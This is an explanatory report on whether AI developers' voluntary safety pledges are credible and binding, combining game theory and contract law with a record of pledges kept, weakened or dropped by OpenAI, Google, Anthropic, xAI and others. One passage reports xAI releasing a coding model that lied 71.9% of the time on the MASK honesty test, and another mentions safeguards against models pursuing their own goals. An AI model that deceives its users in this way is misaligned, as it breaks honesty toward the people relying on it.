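# Making AI Developers' Informal Safety Pledges Credible and Binding

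## What a safety pledge is, and what would make it hold

A safety pledge is a public or private statement by an AI developer about its future conduct on safety, whether or not the law enforces it. Since the late 2010s, companies building the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have made many pledges, including promises to put humanity's interests first, pay for safety research and hold back systems that prove too dangerous. Most of these promises appear in documents that the company can rewrite on its own.

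A pledge is credible if outsiders have good reason to expect the developer to keep it even when doing so puts the developer at a disadvantage. It is binding if someone other than the developer can enforce it, or if the developer cannot change it alone. A pledge can have either property without the other.

### Five kinds of pledge

The broadest pledges are mission statements. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) dates the Charter to 2018. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests before one's own, and normally that person can sue if the duty is breached. The Charter names nobody who could sue on humanity's behalf.

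Promises of resources are more definite. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, an announcement of July 2023, the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the problem of making AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. (The team at the centre of that effort never received the computing power, according to half a dozen people who spoke to Fortune (2024).)

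A threshold promise has the form "if the model can do X, we will do Y first". Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, from such promises. For example, if a model became able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would first introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not get the safeguards ready in time. Anthropic has since given up the unconditional version of the promise to pause.

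Developers have also made joint promises to governments. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, told the White House that internal and external experts would test their systems before release. Making such a promise to a government gives it weight and publicity, but these commitments were voluntary, and no statute required the companies to keep them.

The last kind of pledge is a private assurance to a founder, a donor or an employee. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it early funding, says in his lawsuit against the company that its other leaders assured him it would remain a nonprofit. Outsiders may never learn the exact words of a private assurance. But it was made to a specific person, who may have given up money or a career because of it, and that gives a court more basis for enforcing it than a pledge to humanity in general.

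### Kept without a court, unenforced despite one

Anthropic's threshold policy is the best example of a pledge that a company kept even though nobody could have sued over it. The company calls the policy voluntary, but in May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for the relevant models. These include programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic (2026) reports that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it applied the safeguards anyway in those cases.

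That is evidence that an unenforceable pledge can steer a company. It is weaker evidence that such a pledge is credible, because Anthropic also reports that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and warns that one company alone might be unable to implement the measures needed for more capable models. Outsiders can learn only a little about whether a developer will keep a demanding promise from seeing it keep an easy one.

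Charity law provides the opposite case. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport money for scholarships in medical subjects. The university later closed its nursing school, and the foundation sued, alleging that the money had gone into general funds. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Connecticut held that the foundation lacked standing, meaning the right to bring that claim, and that the power to enforce the restriction belonged to the state's attorney general. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether the university had misused the gift. A restriction like this is legally binding but has no practical effect if the only official who can enforce it has other priorities.

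### Time inconsistency

Economists have shown that a pledge can fail even when the people who made it were sincere and far-sighted.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) noted that corporations enjoy a legal "right" to be sued. He argued that anyone who wants to borrow money or sign a contract needs this right, because nobody will rely on a party that can walk away without penalty. He gave the example of a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner. The prisoner would happily promise not to inform on him, but both know that once free, he would have every reason to talk. Unless they find a way to make the promise binding, the prisoner stays captive, although both would have preferred the bargain.

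The same logic applies to a developer, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a company considers pledging to pause if its model crosses a danger threshold. If people believe the pledge, good researchers join and regulators hold off, which is worth 5 to the company. If it later has to pause, it loses 3.

1. Today, making the pledge and keeping it yields 5 − 3 = 2, and making no pledge yields 0. The pledge is the best plan.
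2. Later, the model crosses the threshold. The company already has the 5. Pausing costs 3 and carrying on costs nothing, so breaking the pledge is now the better choice.
3. A listener who can work through step 2 does so today, expects no pause and withholds the trust. The company gets 0 and the public gets no pause.

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The standard treatment, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), is about governments. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will not pay for dams there. People know that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and army engineers then build the dams. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone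 use it, but fewer people would invent if they expected that.

Their two-period proof is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the first and second periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S a measure of social welfare that depends on all four. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public responds. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on the policy they expect in period two. A government that waits until period two and then does its best takes x₁ as given, and chooses π₂ so that

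(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The plan that is best from the outset satisfies a longer condition:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the later policy's effect, through people's expectations, on their earlier choices. For a developer, π₂ is the decision to pause or carry on, and x₁ is the trust that people extend today. By the time the developer makes that decision, people have already extended their trust, so the term drops out of the calculation.

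In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government wants exactly what is good for the public and takes the whole future into account, yet it still fails to reach the best outcome. A company that also answers to investors and worries about rivals has more reason to depart from its plan, so the model, if anything, understates the problem for companies.

People can learn to discount a promise without knowing any of the mathematics. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, people who have watched earlier flood bailouts come to dismiss the promise of no more bailouts as cheap talk. Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that an AI company's declaration of ethical commitment cannot by itself signal ethical intent, since the company can issue one without changing much of what it does. Signals that require a company to give up more carry more information,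 though Rosenstock warns that a company may be unable to send them and still compete.

A developer can make its pledge credible with a commitment device. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" devices, which change the payoff from each option, from "hard" ones, which remove an option. In the example above, a guaranteed penalty of more than 3 for failing to pause would be a soft device, and handing the power to launch the model to someone else would be a hard one. Reputation can also be a soft device when future trust is worth more than the gain from breaking one promise.

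### Promise, contract, trust and charter

A pledge can take several legal forms. OpenAI's promise of computing power can show in outline how they differ under American law.

OpenAI's public pledge of computing power was a bare promise, meaning that OpenAI received nothing in return. Courts do not usually enforce such promises. The main exception is promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can protect someone who reasonably relied on the promise. If a research institute had paid OpenAI for the same computing power, that exchange would have created a contract, and the institute would have had a claim for its losses if OpenAI never provided it.

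A trust involves handing over property. If OpenAI had given the money for the computers to trustees to spend only on safety research, OpenAI could no longer have redirected it. A trust with a charitable purpose is called a charitable trust.

A corporate charter, also called the articles or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with a state. It sets out the company's purpose and powers, and directors must stay within it. The OpenAI Charter, despite its name, is a statement of principles on a website. But the articles of OpenAI's nonprofit did contain a purpose clause, and campaigners relied on it when they opposed the company's plan to restructure. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, they argued that giving up nonprofit control would exceed the organisation's legal powers. They addressed the letter to the authorities of California and Delaware,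 who could act on that argument.

| Form | Who may enforce it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare promise | Usually nobody; sometimes a person who reasonably relied on it | The promisor |
| Contract | The parties, and occasionally an outsider whom they meant to benefit | The parties, by agreement |
| Private trust | The beneficiaries | Usually a court, or the beneficiaries acting together within limits |
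| Charitable trust | The attorney general, and a few others with a special interest | Usually a court |
| Charter of a business | Shareholders, often on the company's behalf | Directors and shareholders together |
| Charter of a nonprofit | The attorney general, and usually directors or members | Directors or members, under the attorney general's supervision |

Members of the public, whom a safety pledge is supposed to protect, have no general right to enforce any of these.

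### Five tests for any device

Developers and their critics have proposed many ways to make pledges hold, including special classes of shares, deposits of money and new statutes. The same five questions apply to each.

A pledge's enforcer needs standing and a reason to use it. Schelling described a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. This seems to leave the seller no choice but to accept $16,000, but the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A good enforcer is therefore hard to persuade or buy off. Schelling imagined specialised institutions whose whole business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

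**Who can change it, and how easily?** Anthropic describes its policy as a living document, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), expects the company to keep updating its positions and promises openness about when, how and why its principles change. That promise is useful, but it leaves the company free to change them. Even a statute may be easy to change if the legislature itself made the promise. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, gives the example of a 1985 law in which the United States Congress set itself the goal of a balanced budget by 1991, with automatic spending cuts if it fell short. Congress exempted important programmes and rewrote the schedule in 1987, and the 1991 deficit was $265 billion.

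**Can anyone prove a breach?** In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A judge would struggle to determine whether a project fit that description or what its chances were. A breach of a numerical pledge can also be hard to prove. OpenAI promised its 20% of computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that computing power used outside the Superalignment team also counted. Because the pledge covered four years, an early shortfall was hard to call a breach. For such cases, Schelling advised tying the bargain to something visible, even if it only stands in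 for the real aim, as employers do when they pay a salesman by sales rather than effort.

**Is the penalty for a breach larger than the gain?** The two should be compared at the time the company is tempted to break the pledge, which may be years after it was made, when the company is far larger and has more to gain. The penalty also has to be larger if a breach might go unproven. If breaking a pledge gains the company 3 units, and an enforcer would prove the breach only one time in three, the penalty has to exceed 9.

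**Does the pledge survive new leaders or owners?** If only a founder's conscience upholds a pledge, nothing holds the company to it after the founder leaves. Kydland and Prescott traced the problem of governments abandoning their announced plans to the lack of any mechanism that would make future policymakers weigh the effect of their choices on earlier expectations. A company with a new chief executive or majority shareholder is in the same position. Sánchez-Cuenca describes a government that has no wish to repeal its own ban on Sunday trading but writes it into the constitution because its successors might.

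No device is likely to do well in every respect. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that rules are never fully credible, because people can always change them or stop obeying them. Article 79 of the German constitution forbids amendments to certain principles, but on his reading a legislature could amend Article 79 itself. He also finds that the conditions that make a commitment hard to abandon make it hard to adopt, so developers are least likely to accept the strongest devices.

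Developers can have good reasons, as well as bad ones, for being reluctant to bind themselves. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a firm commitment can also be a mistaken one. Their example is Perimeter, the automated system that the Soviet Union built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated. It made the threat believable by leaving little chance for anyone to call off a launch, even one triggered by a false alarm. The stakes in a safety policy are different, but a developer that commits to specific safeguards years ahead may be bound to the wrong ones.

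## Which pledges have been kept, weakened or dropped

Developers have kept many of their safety pledges, mostly pledges to publish a document or run a test. They have weakened or dropped several that would have required them to give up computing power, customers or time. The broadest survey of whether companies kept their pledges covers those made to the White House from July 2023 onwards.

### Eight promises to the White House

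Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. One commitment was to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could use to run it. It became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

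Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Scores varied just as much between commitments:

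| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by simulating attacks and misuse | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
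| Secure model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study has two averages for weight security because Palantir is scored 0% in one and 100% in the other. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored 0%. The top figure of 92% is slightly inflated because companies that make no audio or image models automatically passed most of those indicators. The eight companies that do make them still averaged 84%.

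The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%. This gap does not show that the early signers took their promises more seriously. Six of the seven July signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association whose members include the leading model developers. Those six averaged 74%, while the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. Some of the later signers hardly develop models, so parts of the pledge fit them poorly.

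Scoring companies on public disclosure can understate or overstate how well they kept their pledges. A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Some points were also easy to earn. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them.

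Some of the points reflect specific actions. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to their models for risk assessments. They were also the only companies to show that they had tested for every kind of risk the White House listed.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI also earned the point for advancing safety research, based on evidence through the end of 2024. That year, the company disbanded the team behind its best-known research pledge.

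The Superalignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, ten months after OpenAI promised the computing power. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which fits what Fortune's sources said about the pledge. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its wider research.

That explains why the team disappeared, but not how much computing power the research received. OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet the total, and the pledge has become much easier to keep because the company's computing capacity has grown many times over since 2023. A fifth of what it had then is a small share of what it has now. A yearly minimum would have revealed any shortfall in 2024, when the team still existed and needed the computing power.

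### Google's exclusion of weapons

Google openly abandoned its pledge on weapons. In 2018, employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would continue other kinds of military work.

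The pledge had some effect. Google did not renew its Maven contract, and in October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list, which it could do without anyone else's consent. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together, including on national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out weapons.

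According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also banned military uses but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept narrower limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model, the company refused and lost the contract. The index's reviewers still criticised its military work.

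### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google scored 86% on the White House commitment to public reporting, based on what it had published by the end of 2024. Three months later it released a model without a safety report.

The companies had promised to report on major public releases more powerful than any existing model, including the results of safety tests. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The promise therefore almost certainly covered the model, as Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* contrasted the release with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had published safety documents with their models.

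Google followed in mid-April with a six-page document, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). One governance expert called its safety information "meager", while a Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. In the model card, Google said it would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, with the next due once the 2.5 series was generally available. It would report on dangerous capabilities separately, at regular intervals.

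The dispute was therefore about what counts as a release. The public could use the model from March, but Google labelled it first an experiment and then a preview. The White House text set no date for the report, which left room to argue that neither version was a release. Google published the technical report in June 2025, when it made the model generally available, almost three months after people had started using it.

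The argument continued in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling them (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. An update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own policy requires new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the update, then that it had also run further tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that the Deep Think update was already running on that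 model.

### The Seoul promise, company by company

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks, by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

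MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined days before the deadline. When the deadline passed, most of the original 16 had failed to keep at least part of the promise, according to The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' policies.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines that list with the framework contents recorded in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

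| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Framework with conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Framework with conditions for halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Framework with neither | Cohere |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
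| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

On this evidence, only six of the 20 had written down both parts of the promise to stop. Some of the six have since loosened their terms, including Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

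Gallagher recounts that xAI met the February 2025 deadline with a draft that was mostly placeholders and published a fuller version in August.

The frameworks commit companies to less than their number suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have reached 54%, which suggests that stronger policies were feasible. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like a pause, and a company can hardly break a commitment worded that way.

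### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its latest grades in July 2026. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey that only five of the companies answered. They considered evidence up to 3 June. Reviewers graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

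Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally.

The overall grades measure general safety practice, so a company's grade can differ sharply from its record on promises. DeepSeek received a failing grade but did not break the Seoul promise, because it never signed it. Z.ai signed it but published no framework, and still ranked above xAI, which published one.

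The reviewers' outlook also matters, because several of them share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own controls. That may be fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral promised a framework and then published none. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves.

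### What separates kept from dropped pledges

Whether a company kept a pledge seems to depend most on how much it had to give up. Most Seoul signatories produced a framework, which takes staff time but need not delay a product. OpenAI's pledge would have taken scarce computing power away from its other work, and its own researchers said they did not get it. Pledges can also become harder to keep over time. Google kept its exclusion of weapons for more than six years, then dropped it when the company saw national security work as part of a global competition. Anthropic is the clearest exception, since it kept its pledge knowing that it would lose a Pentagon contract.

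Precise wording has made failures easier to spot without reliably preventing them. In its August 2025 framework, xAI barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Gallagher reports that the company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the score was public, the dispute was about which models the rule covered.

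OpenAI made a similar argument in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI replied that its policy was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

The deadline in the Seoul pledge probably helped. More than half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But the law was also changing. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, and it published its fuller framework in August 2025, the month the EU's obligations for those models took effect. The dates alone don't show whether the Seoul pledge or the law prompted xAI to publish.

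The record offers almost no evidence on whether naming a beneficiary helps. Google's weapons pledge and the two reporting promises gave no outsider a right to demand performance. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team, but the team's members were OpenAI employees whose main remedy was to resign. Musk, by contrast, went to court over the assurance he says he received about OpenAI's nonprofit status.

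These comparisons rest on a few cases, several of them well known because somebody complained. Promises that companies quietly keep attract less attention, so disputed pledges are a poor guide to how often companies break promises. The possible causes are also hard to separate. The Seoul promise was fairly cheap to keep, had a deadline and involved two governments, while OpenAI's computing pledge was expensive and had no interim targets. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) warns that its comparison of six ways of governing AI can suggest patterns but cannot establish causes, and the same caution applies here. None of the four pledges carried an agreed penalty, so these cases cannot show whether a penalty would have changed the outcome.

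## Incomplete contracts: who decides what the pledge left open

Economists call an agreement an incomplete contract if it leaves open what must be done in some situations. Google's pledge left open whether a preview counts as a release, and xAI's left open whether its limit on lying covers a coding model, so each company decided for itself.

Almost every long-term agreement has such gaps, partly because people cannot foresee everything. In April 2026, Anthropic defined a threshold by how much AI was speeding up AI research. By July, people discussing the threshold had found an awkward case, in which AI helps research enormously but overall progress gets no faster.

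Even foreseeable cases take time to write down, and the text can quickly go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve specific tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often.

Other gaps exist because a fact is not verifiable, meaning nobody can prove it to a court or other outside judge. A company's engineers may all believe a model is dangerous but have little to show a judge beyond their opinions. A clause that depends on such a fact is hard to enforce, so people often leave it out or word it vaguely.

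### Residual control

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked who decides when a contract doesn't cover a situation. In business, it is usually the owner of the asset concerned. The right to decide whatever an agreement leaves open is called residual control. It matters even if the parties can renegotiate later, because whoever holds it can negotiate better terms. People anticipate those terms when they decide how much work or money to put in beforehand.

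Grossman and Hart applied the idea to American insurance, where some agents own their client lists and others work from lists the insurer owns. An agent who does not own the list may find loyal customers and then lose the benefit of having found them. Grossman and Hart therefore expected agents to own the list where keeping customers depends heavily on the agent's effort. The industry broadly fits this prediction. Agents own the list more often in property insurance than in whole life insurance, where customers tend to stay anyway.

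Control of an asset also affects people who own nothing. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) imagined a chef who can put in effort costing 100 to prepare a service worth 240 to a tycoon on a yacht. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon split the 240 equally, so the chef gets 120 and the effort is worthwhile. If the skipper owns the yacht, all three have to agree, and the chef gets only 80, which is less than the effort costs.

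A safety researcher at an AI company is in a position similar to the chef's. Tests designed for one company's models may take years to develop and be worth little elsewhere. The researcher has more reason to develop them if the person who controls releases is likely to use the results.

### One release decision under three arrangements

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that poses "unacceptable risk". Releasing its latest model would benefit the company by 5. It would harm the public by 8 in a dangerous state of the world and by 2 in a mild one. The pledge mentions neither state, and a court could not tell them apart.

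If we count everyone's gains and losses, a release makes the world 3 worse off in the dangerous state and 3 better off in the mild state, so the best rule is to release the model only in the mild state.

| Who decides | Result in the dangerous state | Result in the mild state | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Safety trustee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Managers, unless a test raises an alarm | −0.6 | +2.4 | 0.9 |
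| Best possible rule | 0 | +3 | 1.5 |

Managers who care only about the company release the model in both states, because the company gains 5 either way. A trustee who cares only about harm to the public blocks it in both, because the public loses either way. Managers do better than the trustee if the dangerous state is less likely than the other state, and worse if it is more likely.

The arrangement in the third row comes from *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992), which studies an entrepreneur who has no money and an investor. The entrepreneur enjoys running the business and may keep it going for too long, while the investor looks only at the financial return and may close it too soon. If neither person's interests reliably match the total benefit, transferring control when a verifiable signal arrives can be best. Ordinary debt works roughly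 this way. The owner runs the firm until it misses a payment, and then the creditors gain power over it.

For the AI company, the signal could be an outside laboratory's test. Managers decide unless the model fails, in which case the trustee does. In the table, the test is assumed to be right four times in five. In the dangerous state, it misses the danger one time in five, for an average loss of 0.6. In the mild state, four releases in five go ahead, for an average gain of 2.4.

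Let p be the probability of the dangerous state, a the probability of an alarm in that state, and b the probability of a false alarm in the mild state. With these payoffs, transferring control on an alarm beats leaving managers in charge if

pa > (1 − p)b.

The condition requires that a model that sets off the alarm is more likely to be dangerous than harmless. If only one model in ten is dangerous, the same test does not meet this condition (0.08 against 0.18). It blocks so many harmless models that the average result is 2.1, compared with 2.4 if managers always decide.

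That changes if the harm is much larger. If the dangerous state still occurs one time in ten but causes a harm of 80, leaving the decision to managers produces an average loss of 4.8, while using the test produces an average gain of 0.66. An imperfect alarm is therefore easiest to justify for catastrophic risks. Managers must also be unable to interfere with it. In the equal-odds case, if they could suppress half of all alarms, the benefit would fall from 0.9 to 0.45.

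### Why the public cannot buy a better result

Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the best outcome whoever had the right to decide. If managers were in control in the dangerous state, the public could pay them 6 to hold the model back, which is more than the 5 the company would give up and less than the 8 the public would otherwise lose. If the trustee were in control in the mild state, the company could pay the public 3 for permission.

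If one unit is $1 billion and the harm is spread evenly over eight billion people, each person loses $1 in the dangerous state. To outbid the company's gain, they would each have to give more than 62.5 cents. Most would not pay, because one person's contribution makes almost no difference and people who give nothing get the same protection. Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem, since each person could hold out for a larger payment.

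Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied this difficulty in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, if each person privately knows what a project is worth to them and nobody can be forced to pay, the chance of agreeing on a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. The problem is harder for AI because most people cannot tell which state of the world they are in, and some of those affected have not been born. Letting a company collect money for holding back a dangerous model would also give it a reason to build one.

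A trustee can bargain on everyone's behalf, for example by allowing a release in the mild state in return for 3 paid into a public fund. But the trustee must not be able to keep any of the money. Otherwise the company might privately pay the trustee 1 to allow a release that costs the public 8, much as Schelling's house seller could pay a third party to cancel the buyer's bet.

### Could a cleverer contract fill the gap?

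In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Maskin and Tirole argued that the parties to a contract may not need to describe future events in advance. If they can foresee how much each possible outcome would be worth to them, they can agree on a procedure that later gives them reason to reveal what happened. The following procedure for the release example uses a method Moore and Repullo developed in 1988. It assumes that the trustee has a fund to spend on the public's behalf and that both the trustee and the company know the true harm.

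1. The trustee announces a harm of 2 or 8. If the trustee announces 2, the company releases the model. If the trustee announces 8, the company either holds it back or challenges the announcement.
2. If the company challenges, the trustee pays a fine of 10. The company then has to offer the public 5 for permission to release.
3. If the trustee accepts, the company pays the 5, releases the model and receives the fine. If the trustee refuses, the company holds the model back and pays a fine of 10 as well, and both fines go to an outsider.

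Suppose the harm is 2 but the trustee announces 8. The company challenges, and the trustee accepts the 5 because it more than covers the harm. Including the fine, the public ends up 7 worse off, compared with 2 if the trustee had been honest. If the harm is 8, the trustee would refuse the 5, so the company would lose 10 by challenging. The trustee therefore tells the truth in both cases, nobody pays a fine, and the company releases the model only when it should.

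This procedure can fail if the parties can renegotiate. Suppose the harm is 8 and the company challenges anyway. The two sides now stand to lose a combined 20 to an outsider, so both want to call the procedure off. The trustee may have to concede something to get the company's agreement, and a company that expects a concession has a reason to make a false challenge. Maskin and Tirole's result can still hold with renegotiation, but only under further assumptions, such as how much the parties dislike risk. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) describes a setting in which, if the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, a contract becomes almost worthless as the number of possible situations grows.

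For AI, the assumption that both sides know the harm is probably even harder to defend. The company usually knows more about its model than a trustee does, and neither may know how much damage the model would cause. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) showed that even slight doubts about what the other side knows can bring back lying. People also act more emotionally than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments by Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), large fines led people to retaliate against justified challenges.

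*Contracts as Reference Points* (2008) offers a different account of why contracts stay simple. Hart and Moore argued that a contract shapes what people feel entitled to, and that someone who gets less may respond by doing only the minimum, which they called shading. Suppose a company promises safety researchers between 10% and 20% of its computing power. The researchers feel entitled to 20%, and the product teams feel that 10% is enough. Wherever managers set the figure in that range, the gaps between what each group feels entitled to and what it gets add up to 10% of the computing power. A fixed 15% would leave less to resent, but the company could not adjust it as needs changed.

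Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) found some support for this in an experiment in which sellers shaded more often under flexible contracts than under fixed-price ones. The theory also suggests that weakening even an unenforceable pledge may hurt a company, because its staff will judge the new version by the old one.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success and to help it instead. This promise is an incomplete contract in almost every respect. It defines only loosely when OpenAI would have to act, and it leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so the two companies would still have had to agree on terms at that point.

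OpenAI also named nobody to judge whether a project qualified. Residual control therefore stayed with its own managers and board, who would have had to stop competing if one did. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders. Its main business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

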